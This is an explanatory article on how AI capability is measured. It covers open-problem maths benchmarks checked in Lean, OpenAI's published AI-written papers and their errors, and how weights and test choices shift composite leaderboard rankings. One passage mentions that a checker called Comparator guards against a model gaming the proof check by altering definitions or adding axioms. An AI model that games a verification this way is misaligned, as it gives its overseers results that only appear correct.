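The correctness of a proof, unlike that of a forecast, doesn't depend on luck. Epoch AI's original FrontierMath used new, very hard problems that people had written for it and already solved. Most have a final answer that can be checked objectively, according to systems-analysis.ru. But people could make mistakes in the problems and answers, and a correction in June 2026 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Finding a wrong answer in the key requires redoing some very hard mathematics.

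Open problems have no answer key that could contain errors, but a benchmark still needs a way to recognise a solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) compares several methods. One is to ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph. Most open problems don't have that form, and the task is impossible if no such object exists. FrontierMath: Open Problems is one such set, and its makers estimate that 10 to 40 percent of its problems are impossible for this reason. First Proof instead had a pool of thirty experts referee 39 written proofs by AI systems. Referees can judge clarity and novelty as well as correctness, but they would have to referee a new set of proofs for every new model.

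Adamczewski and Bloom chose Lean, a programming language for proofs. The writer states the theorem and every step in Lean's notation, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A proof that passes is correct, no matter who wrote it or how odd it looks. A second program, Comparator, guards against cheating by confirming that the model has proved exactly the statement it was given, without changing a definition or adding an axiom. Bugs in the kernel, in Comparator or in its isolated workspace could still let a bad proof through, but this should be very rare.

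Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Someone still has to confirm this and judge whether the result matters, according to a SiliconANGLE (2026) report on earlier OpenAI proofs. The first part of Erdős problem 741, for example, is ambiguous because it concerns the "density" of a set of numbers, a word with several technical meanings. An AI system disproved the statement for one meaning and proved it for a second, and the question is still open for a third. The system had resolved nine formal statements from seven problems, all with valid proofs, but Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

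People must therefore judge whether each problem is stated correctly, much as they must judge whether a coding benchmark's tests are correct. But a statement of a line or two is far easier to check than the answer to a research problem. Of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős, 50 came from a public library, and AI wrote the other 18, which Bloom reviewed.

The bigger drawback is that Lean rejects proofs a mathematician would accept. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's solution to the unit distance problem, which took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The prose proof cites a deep earlier theorem that Lean's library didn't contain, so the formal version had to prove that theorem too. A model that fails may have found the right argument but run out of money while formalizing it.

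### Two solved problems out of 68

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website of more than 1,200 problems that Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed or popularised. He picked those that seemed most difficult and interesting from the 652 still open in August 2026. He required that a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human had found it. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, no internet access and no human help.

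A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. The researchers gave Astra further attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved 5 across all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
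| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two from 1 to 2ⁿ⁻¹ form one such set. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of any such set always exceeds some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that, for large enough n, the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes.

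Astra produced one of these disproofs during the benchmark run, but it doesn't count because it exceeded the $300 spending limit. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the researchers charged it at an older model's rates and later found that the disproof had cost $405. This left the score at 2 instead of 3. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 for less than $300 every time but never solved the other three for that amount, so 2 out of 68 is probably a stable result at that budget. With a $700 limit, the score could have been as high as 5. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solved problem, compared with about $10,000 per solved problem in the benchmark run.

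### The 722 manuscripts

The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that, with AI results in mathematics, "successes are announced and failures are not". When OpenAI reported ten advances by its Astra model in August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company admitted failing on other problems but didn't say how many.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, and this time it disclosed how many problems it had posed. There were about 4,000, and the company sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The ratio of groups to problems, 9 percent, isn't a success rate, because a group can hold several results and OpenAI published only those it considered significant. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases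 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that the company kept its prompts private, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped the model, and that an advisory group of mathematicians did not endorse the findings.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two related ones, and the company revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). These 17 papers make up 2.4 percent of the release, a figure that includes only faults found very quickly. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, which can't contain a sign error like this one, but the rest need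 human readers to check them.

Some of the manuscripts are hard to read. Channel 24's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) relays an article in which Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who looked up a problem that had long interested him. He found the text so unclear that he would have rejected it at once as a journal referee. Such a proof may still be correct, but other mathematicians can't do much with it yet.

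### What a count of solved problems can show

Bloom estimated that AI had solved three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. On 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of his 68 as solved, by people or by AI, many of them in OpenAI's release. As a rate, that is a jump from at most five in all previous years to 17 in under three months.

Much of the jump must be real, because most of these problems had received much attention over decades, and Bloom had fixed the list before the release, so OpenAI could not have filled it with easy ones. But the count is weak evidence of when the ability appeared, because many solutions became public on one day that OpenAI chose. The 17 also can't be compared with Astra's 2, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the new model would have solved in one attempt at $300.

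Before this list existed, people often counted solved problems on Bloom's whole website, a practice he has criticised. Many of the first problems AI solved there were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website drew attention to them, and they needed only simple changes to well-known techniques. Suppose a catalogue holds 100 neglected problems of difficulty 3, five of difficulty 4 and 40 of difficulty 5. A model that starts at difficulty 3 and improves by one level a year will solve 100 problems in the first year, five in the second and 40 in the third. The yearly count falls and then rises even though the model improves at a constant pace.

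Bloom's selection removes most of the easy problems, but the rest are still not equal or fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, in which every pair of members has a different sum, and one new idea might conceivably solve all seven. Three are versions of a single question, whether it takes five, six or seven colours to paint the plane so that no two points one unit apart share a colour. A proof of any one of these three would settle the other two, so one proof would raise the count by three.

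Contamination will also return as solutions appear in print. Epoch AI can then drop every problem that someone solved before a new model's training ended, and compare all models on the rest. This is fair to the new model, but all the models tested by that date will score zero, because the filter removes every problem they solved. The comparison can show that the new model is better, but not by how much.

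One response would be to weight the problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes how its other set of open problems is sorted into tiers of significance based on mathematicians' opinions. The tiers give readers some idea of whether a solution matters, but significance isn't the same as difficulty. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously hard problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed.

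## Averages with chosen weights: how the weights decide the result

Epoch AI's tiers of significance roughly indicate how much each solved problem should count. A weighted index uses exact weights, so anyone can calculate how much the result depends on them. A small change in the weights is often enough to change the winner.

### Two models, five ways to combine their scores

Suppose model A scores 90, 40 and 50 percent on three benchmarks, and model B scores 70, 60 and 45.

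| Method | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 58.3 | A |
| Weights of 25, 50 and 25 percent | 55 | 58.75 | B |
| Geometric mean | 56.5 | 57.4 | B |
| Equal weights, after correcting test 1 for guessing | 56.7 | 48.3 | A |
| Weights of 25, 50 and 25 percent, after the same correction | 52.5 | 51.25 | A |

With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, A's lead over B is 20w₁ − 20w₂ + 5w₃. If tests 1 and 3 count equally, B goes ahead once test 2 counts for more than 38.5 percent, only about five percentage points above an equal share.

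The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so it penalises uneven results. Whether that penalty is appropriate depends on the work. If a firm has many separate tasks, a third of each type, the ordinary average gives the share that a model will complete. But if every job needs one task of each type and fails if any of the three fails, then, assuming failures are independent, A completes 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 18 percent of the jobs and B completes 18.9 percent. The geometric mean ranks models in the same order as these products.

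If test 1 has two options per question, random answers score 50 percent, and the correction for guessing turns a raw score s into 100 × (s − 50)/(100 − 50). A's 90 becomes 80 and B's 70 becomes 40. A's lead under equal weights grows from 1.7 points to 8.3, and A also overtakes B under the other weights. Stretching a test's scale affects the ranking in the same way as raising its weight.

### Tests that no longer separate the models

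Suppose A's successors gain 10 points a year on every test. The index rises from 60 to 70 in the first year, when test 1 reaches 100. After that, only the other two scores can rise, so the index gains 6.7 points a year. The models are still improving on those two tests as fast as before, and may still be getting better at whatever test 1 measures. In practice the slowdown starts earlier, because the last few questions that models get wrong are often the hardest or have faulty answers. Replacing test 1 with a harder test gives the index room to rise again, but scores from before and after the change are no longer comparable.

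A saturated test also loses its influence on the ranking. *StoreBench* (2026), which has AI agents run a simulated shop, gives 70 percent of the weight to business performance, 20 percent to reliability and 10 percent to continuity. It lists the total scores of seven models under three sets of weights, which is enough to calculate the component scores. Every model's continuity score comes out at about 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so continuity adds about 0.1 to every total and has practically no effect on the order.

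Small tests, by contrast, can influence the ranking mainly through luck. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) points out that the random error of an equally weighted average behaves like that of its smallest test. If test 3 in the example has only 100 questions, and the two models' errors are independent, the gap between A and B on it has a standard error of about 7 points. A third of that, 2.4 points, passes into the average, which is more than A's lead of 1.7 points.

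### Dividing by a reference score

Computer engineers ran into similar problems decades ago. They often divided a computer's result on each program by a reference computer's result and averaged the ratios. In *How not to lie with statistics*, Fleming and Wallace (1986) argued that the arithmetic mean of such ratios leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them.

The same thing happens with A and B. A's scores divided by B's are 1.29, 0.67 and 1.11, which average 1.02, so A seems 2 percent better. B's scores divided by A's are 0.78, 1.5 and 0.9, which average 1.06, so B seems 6 percent better. With the geometric mean, B is 1.6 percent ahead in both cases. The textbook note *Choosing the Right Mean* explains that the geometric mean of the ratios equals the ratio of the geometric means, so the choice of reference cancels out. This matters for any AI index that divides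 scores by a human baseline.

The geometric mean isn't always the best choice. A computer that needs 1 second for one program and 1,000 for another has the same geometric mean as one that needs 10 and 100, but the first takes 1,001 seconds to run both and the second takes 110. Someone who wants both programs finished should compare the totals.

### Choosing the tests is also choosing weights

Leaving a test out gives it a weight of zero. In the example, A wins if the index contains only tests 1 and 3, B wins with only tests 2 and 3, and the models tie with only tests 1 and 2.

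*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked 55 language models on every possible choice of four tests from the eight in SuperGLUE, a set of language tests. Six different models came first in at least one of the 70 resulting rankings, and almost 60 of the rankings differed in their top three.

Adding a test that resembles an existing one has a similar effect. If someone adds an exact copy of test 2 to the example and weights all four tests equally, the three original tests effectively have weights of 25, 50 and 25 percent, and B wins. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) found a real case in the Open LLM Leaderboard, on which the company Hugging Face ranked 4,576 models by their average on six tests. Two of the tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96.

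Sha and Zhao estimate how many independent things a set of tests measures with

ED = 1/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the share of the variation between models that lies along one independent direction. ED (effective dimensionality) is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 6 if it is spread equally over six. The leaderboard's value was 1.7, because a single direction accounted for about 76 percent of the variation.

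They then drew 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38 percent of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the random weights stayed closer to equal, the leader changed in 12 percent. Removing MMLU-Pro moved the leader to fourth place, although nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten.

These figures are probably less alarming than they look. There are thousands of entries, many of them retrained versions of the same models, so the top scores are likely to be close together and a small change can alter which one is first. Sha and Zhao also conclude that the choice of tests matters more than the choice of weights. But removing a test is the same as setting its weight to zero, so the comparison depends on how far the weights are allowed to vary.

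### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Since averages depend so much on each test's scale, one might ignore the scores and use only the order of the models on each test, as if the tests were voters. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) proposed voting rules for benchmarks partly for this reason. But these rules face a famous limit, which the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, adapted his theorem to benchmarks. No rule that uses only rankings can meet all of these conditions:

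- **Universality.** The rule gives a complete and consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of test rankings, with at least three models and three tests. (Arrow's original needs only two voters.)
- **Pareto efficiency.** If every test ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
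- **Non-dictatorship.** No single test always determines the overall order by itself.

If a third model, C, scores 65, 50 and 55, majority voting across the tests gives no consistent ranking. A beats B on tests 1 and 3, B beats C on tests 1 and 2, and C beats A on tests 2 and 3, so the three models form a cycle.

Average rank avoids cycles but breaks the independence condition. When only A and B are compared, A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Suppose two weaker models join the comparison, D with scores of 60, 50 and 40 and E with 55, 45 and 35. Both score between A and B on test 2 and below them on the other tests, so A drops to fourth on test 2 and its average rank becomes 2. B's is still 1.67, so B now leads A, even though neither A's nor B's scores have changed.

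This also happens with real models. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, compared 23 older language models on accuracy, speed and similar measures across the 57 subjects of MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. They found majority cycles in 51 subjects, and in 44 they could reverse the order of two models by adding another model. On world history, adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, below GPT-3.5. Llama-2 was the least accurate model in the comparison, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. The study searched for such cases, so its counts show that they are easy to find but don't measure how often they occur in published leaderboards.

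Arrow's theorem is a weaker objection to benchmarks than it may seem, because real tests don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Suppose the models can be lined up, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each measure's rankings fall steadily on either side of its top-ranked model. Majority voting among the measures then gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern across all subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures they checked.

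The theorem also doesn't apply to averages of scores, which use more information than the order of the models. A's average is 60 and B's is 58.3 no matter how many other models take part, unless a component's scores depend on the other entrants, as CASP's z-scores and Elo ratings do. But averaging assumes that the components' scales are comparable, and that assumption is hard to justify.

### Why more varied tests give the weights more influence

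Zhang and Hardt measured how sensitive rankings are to changes that should be irrelevant. For averaged scores, they replaced some answers in some tests' answer keys with random ones, which should leave each test's ranking of the models unchanged. If test 1 has two-option questions and half the answers in its key become random, A's score falls from 90 to 70 and B's from 70 to 60. A is still better on test 1, but B now leads under equal weights, 55 to 53.3.

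They compared this sensitivity with how much the tests disagree about the order of the models. In seven benchmarks that average scores and eleven that combine rankings, greater disagreement went with greater sensitivity. The benchmarks were all from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers measured sensitivity as the largest change in ranking they could cause, so ordinary errors should do less damage. The pattern still makes sense, because if every test ranks the models in the same order, any weights will reproduce that order. But then one test would have been enough to rank them. People combine tests because they measure different things, and those differences are why the weights matter.

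Sha and Zhao prove a related limit for an index of two tests. If the tests have correlation ρ, no choice of positive weights can give the index a correlation above

√((1 + ρ)/2)

with both of them. Equal weights reach this limit. After rescaling both tests to a variance of 1, their sum has variance 2 + 2ρ and covariance 1 + ρ with each test, and (1 + ρ)/√(2 + 2ρ) simplifies to the formula. For BBH and MMLU-Pro the limit is 0.99, so an average of the two represents both well.

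Among 188 well-known models, the limit was only 0.42 for MATH and MuSR, which test mathematics and reasoning, because models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other (ρ = −0.64). Across all 4,576 models, the correlation between the two scores was about +0.5, probably because larger models do better on both. The same index can therefore be informative for comparing small models with large ones but nearly useless within a narrower group.

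*StoreBench* found that the weights had little effect on the results for current models. The table shows each model's scores for business performance and reliability (reliability is calculated from the totals), and its rank under two sets of weights for business, reliability and continuity.

| Model | Business | Reliability | Rank with 70/20/10 | Rank with 50/40/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1 | 1 |
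| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.47 | 0.81 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.44 | 0.72 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.40 | 0.80 | 6 | 5 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 7 | 7 |

Only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol change places. The third option, business performance alone, gives the same order as 70/20/10. These are only three sets of weights, and business performance counts for at least half in each. But the top three are in the same order on reliability as on business performance, so no mixture of those two would reorder them. The ranking is stable because the components mostly give the same order, as in CASP.

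### Equal weights and the AGI score

Equal weights still reflect a choice about how to divide up the subject. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It assigns 10 percent of the total to each of ten abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence based on a century of research with cognitive tests.

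| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

Three of the ten abilities concern memory, so memory counts for 30 percent of the score. If the theory had counted memory as one ability out of eight, GPT-5 would have scored 65 percent and GPT-4 would have scored 29 percent.

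GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on every ability, so no set of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But the size of the improvement depends on the weights. The score rises from 60 to 97 percent if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count, and from 20 to 27 percent if only the three memory abilities count. The AGI score is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 is better than GPT-4, but it doesn't reliably measure by how much.

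Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an average lets strengths make up for a complete failure. A system that can't store new memories isn't generally intelligent, he argues, however good it is at mathematics. He proposes a family of means,

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p)/n)^(1/p)

The ordinary average has p = 1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. Lower values of p penalise weaknesses more. Fourati averages the result over all p from −1 to 1, which gives 7 percent for GPT-4 and 24 percent for GPT-5. His ordinary average for GPT-5 is 58 percent, apparently from a slightly different version of the scores.

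The objection is good, but the proposed measure is also partly arbitrary. The geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. He reports a geometric mean of 16 percent for GPT-5, which matches replacing zeros with one millionth of full marks. Replacing them with one hundredth would give about 39 percent. Raising only memory storage from 0 to 30 percent, an improvement Fourati considers for a future model, would raise the ordinary average by 3 points and the geometric mean from 16 to about 55 percent.

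Fourati also argues that his figure of 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning test on which two versions of the model scored about 18 and 10 percent. This is weak support for his figure, because an easier or harder test would have given a different percentage.

Dehghani and colleagues made almost the opposite complaint, that averages are unfair to models that do one thing extremely well. Both can be right. A definition of general intelligence should probably not let skill in mathematics make up for amnesia, but someone who buys a model only for mathematics has no reason to care about its amnesia.

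Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated much of this. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and that a system that scores 90 percent but has no memory storage would be severely limited. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. But they also compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which fits Fourati's approach better than their own average.

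The theory's age is an advantage because nobody chose the ten abilities to make a particular AI look good or bad. However, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. The theory also describes people, whose abilities tend to rise and fall together. The weights matter much more for GPT-5 than for people, because GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage.

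### Weights from how people work

Another approach is to weight each capability by how much some group of users needs it. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis released indices for six professional fields. According to its *Capability Indexes Methodology*, the weights reflect how often each capability appears in a field's real tasks, based on a classification of work activities like O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. The table gives the weights, in percent, as of late November 2026.

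| Field | Knowledge of the field | Avoiding made-up facts | Office projects | Use of business apps | Reasoning | Long documents | Science and coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 25 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Strategy and operations | 25 | 5 | 30 | 35 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Law | 30 | 15 | 25 | 5 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 25 | 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Engineering | 30 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
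| Economics | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 25 | 15 | 0 |

These weights have a meaning that equal weights lack. If half of a firm's tasks resemble test 2 in the worked example and a quarter resemble each of the others, an average with weights of 25, 50 and 25 percent estimates the share of its tasks that a model will complete, and the firm should choose B. This works only if the tests represent the firm's tasks. For reasoning in both law and healthcare, the methodology lists HLE-Diamond, the set of very hard academic questions. A good result on it may be weak evidence of how well a model interprets a statute or a patient's symptoms.

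A rare problem can also matter more than a common one. A lawyer may rarely need to worry about an invented court case, but one can do more harm than many clumsy summaries. Artificial Analysis gives avoiding made-up facts a weight of 15 percent in law, and frequency alone seems unlikely to explain that figure. All the weights are multiples of five, which suggests some judgement went into them. The first two columns of the table both come from one test, AA-Omniscience, so that test supplies 45 percent of the law index.

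The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that, at the launch, Claude Fable 5 led the indices for all six fields and two older indices, while the order below first place varied considerably. None of the indices includes price, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. Many firms would prefer DeepSeek V4 Pro, which cost $0.03 per task in strategy and operations, to Claude Fable 5, which scored 12 points higher but cost $3.48.

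Another option is to use a statistical model to estimate from the scores how much each benchmark should count, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does.

### Reporting a ranking over a range of weights

Readers can see explicit weights, dispute them and replace them. If the component scores are public, a law firm that worries more about invented cases can double the weight on that component and recalculate the ranking. This is harder with weights that nobody stated, such as those that result from including two similar tests or nine times as many questions of one kind as of another.

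An index's makers can also do the recalculation themselves. They should decide which weights are defensible before they see the results, or they may be tempted to choose a range that keeps their preferred model on top. They only need to check the corners of the allowed range. A's lead over B is a linear function of the weights, so if A leads at every corner, it leads everywhere inside the range. If each weight must be between 25 and 50 percent, the corners are the three ways of giving one test 50 percent and the others 25. A leads by 6.25 points at one corner and 2.5 at another, but trails by 3.75 at the third, so their order depends on which of these weights are used.

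| Allowed range for each weight | Share of weightings with A ahead | A's largest lead | B's largest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40% | 97.5% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 to 50% | 77.5% | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 0 to 100% | 60% | 20 | 20 |

The shares treat all weights in the range as equally reasonable, which is itself a choice, and they ignore luck in the scores, so they are not probabilities that A is better. The break-even point is often more useful. B wins once test 2 counts for more than 38.5 percent, with the other two tests weighted equally, so readers only have to decide whether test 2 should count for more or less than that for their purposes.

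When the order of two models isn't settled, the report can leave them unranked. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024), which deals with algorithms rather than AI models, treats Arrow's theorem as a difficulty for every method that forces several rankings into one complete order. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), a test of how far prompts shift the way language models express themselves, is an example of a more modest report. It combines its measurements with constants set by judgement, then recalculates the ranking under other rules. Equal weights give a rank correlation of 0.929 with the published order, which means that one pair of the eight models changes places. Every composite rule tried puts the same four models at the top and the same two at the bottom. The paper acknowledges that the order within the top three depends on the weights, though its published ranking names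 a winner.

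## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: how its 2026 revisions moved the ranking

Artificial Analysis publishes the weights of its Intelligence Index, but it often changes both the weights and the tests. The index's version history lists nine versions for 2026, four of them from September. That month, Claude Fable 5.1 lost a clear lead over GPT-6 Astra, although neither model had changed.

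### What version 5.0.1 contains

The current version, 5.0.1, weights four categories equally. The table lists the nine tests as Artificial Analysis describes them. A test counts as private if the company or the test's makers keep its tasks or answers secret.

| Category | Test | Weight | What settles the result | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Language-model judges, converted to Elo | Yes |
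| | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Program | Yes |
| | GDP.pdf | 5% | Language model with written criteria | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Program and language model | Yes |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Program | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Program | No |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Program with physicists' answers | Yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Answer key read by a language model | Yes |
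| | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer key read by a language model | No |

Programs alone grade 30 percent of the index, or 40 percent with CritPt, on which a program compares numbers, formulas and Python functions with the physicists' answers. For another 25 percent, a language model only matches replies to an answer key. Judges' preferences between two pieces of work count only in AA-Briefcase, so they affect at most 15 percent of the index.

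Even tests graded by programs involve choices about scoring. On AutomationBench-AA, a model gets partial credit for the objectives it completes, but no credit if it breaks a rule, such as a requirement to leave certain records alone. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5 percent in September, though it fully completed only 41.6 percent of the tasks. Counting only complete successes would have lowered its index score by 1.3 points. SciCode, a scientific programming test that was in the index until October, originally gave programs 60 seconds to run. Artificial Analysis raised the limit to 300 seconds because some correct code was too slow to pass under the old one.

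Scores also depend on which language model grades the answers. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that graded three of its tests and, in the same version, updated a test of customer service at a bank. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. Some of that gain may come from the updated bank test rather than the new graders.

### Elo ratings from language-model judges

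AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks from four simulated business projects. One task, for example, is to write a report from thousands of emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. Judges compare two models' submissions for the same task, choosing a winner or calling a tie on depth of analysis and, separately, on professional presentation. They also check each submission against a list of yes-or-no criteria, and software turns those results into artificial matches between models. Artificial Analysis combines the results for analysis, presentation and the criteria into one Elo rating.

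For each comparison of submissions, the software draws one model from a panel of Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that model alone decides the result. This spreads any favouritism evenly among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but other companies have no model on the panel.

Such favouritism probably has little effect on the index. Suppose an Anthropic model and a Kimi model do equally good work, Claude picks the Anthropic model 65 percent of the time, and the other two judges are neutral. The Anthropic model then wins 55 percent of the comparisons, a lead of 35 Elo points. An index point is worth about 133 Elo points, because AA-Briefcase spreads its 15 index points over a range of 2,000 Elo points. The bias would therefore add about a quarter of an index point to the Anthropic model's score.

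Judges also make mistakes, and since version 4.3.2 Artificial Analysis has allowed for them with a model called Crowd-BT, an extension of Bradley-Terry. In its usual form,

P(judge picks A) = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

where p is the Bradley-Terry probability that A's work is better and q is the probability that the judge reports the better work correctly. If judges pick A in 74 percent of comparisons and never err, A leads by 182 Elo points. If they are right only 90 percent of the time, p must be 80 percent to produce the same votes, and A's lead becomes 241 points. The estimate of the judges' reliability therefore stretches or shrinks the rating scale. Artificial Analysis reports that ratings shifted when it adopted the model but that the order mostly stayed the same.

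A model's Elo rating can also change whenever new models join. To keep these changes from altering old index scores, Artificial Analysis freezes the rating used in a model's index score when it adds the model. The rating on the model's page can still change, which is one reason Raschka's gallery of models uses the official total instead of recalculating it from the parts.

### Three versions in one week of September

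OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Artificial Analysis published version 4.2 of the index the next day and had moved to 4.3 by 9 September.

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Fable's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 | 0 |

The scores for the first two versions come from press reports. Artificial Analysis (2026) confirmed in its announcement of 4.2 that Fable was ahead of Astra, and in its announcement of 4.3 that both scored 53. Astra also overtook Claude Opus 5, which scored 63 under 4.1.1 and 51 under 4.3.

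The next table shows how the percentage weights changed, starting with those Artificial Analysis (2026) set for version 4.1 in June. Version 4.1.1 changed only the graders and one dataset.

| Test | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work from 44 occupations) | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| AA-Briefcase | 0 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 14 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
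| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| SciCode | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| AA-Omniscience | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| HLE-Diamond | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| GPQA Diamond | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 6 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
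| GDP.pdf | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| CritPt (hard subset of v2 from 5.0) | 6 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of private tests | 18 | 40 | 45 | 60 |

Version 4.2 moved 34 percent of the weight from some tests to others, and version 4.3 replaced tests that carried another 15 percent. Astra clearly outscored Fable on two of the new tests, by 7 points on GDP.pdf and 7.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and each lead was worth 0.7 index points. Fable scored higher on AA-Briefcase, the largest new test.

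The comparison between Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, shows the effect of the revisions in more detail. OODA Loop's brief *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* repeats an early assessment that the two performed similarly on the index. Under 4.2 Astra was 4 points ahead, and under 4.3 it was 6 ahead. The component results that Artificial Analysis (2026) gave for 4.3 account for nearly all of that lead. (The rows with Elo ratings assume the present range of 2,000 points.)

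| Component | Astra compared with Sol | Weight | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, made-up answers | 51% instead of 92% | 5% | +2.1 |
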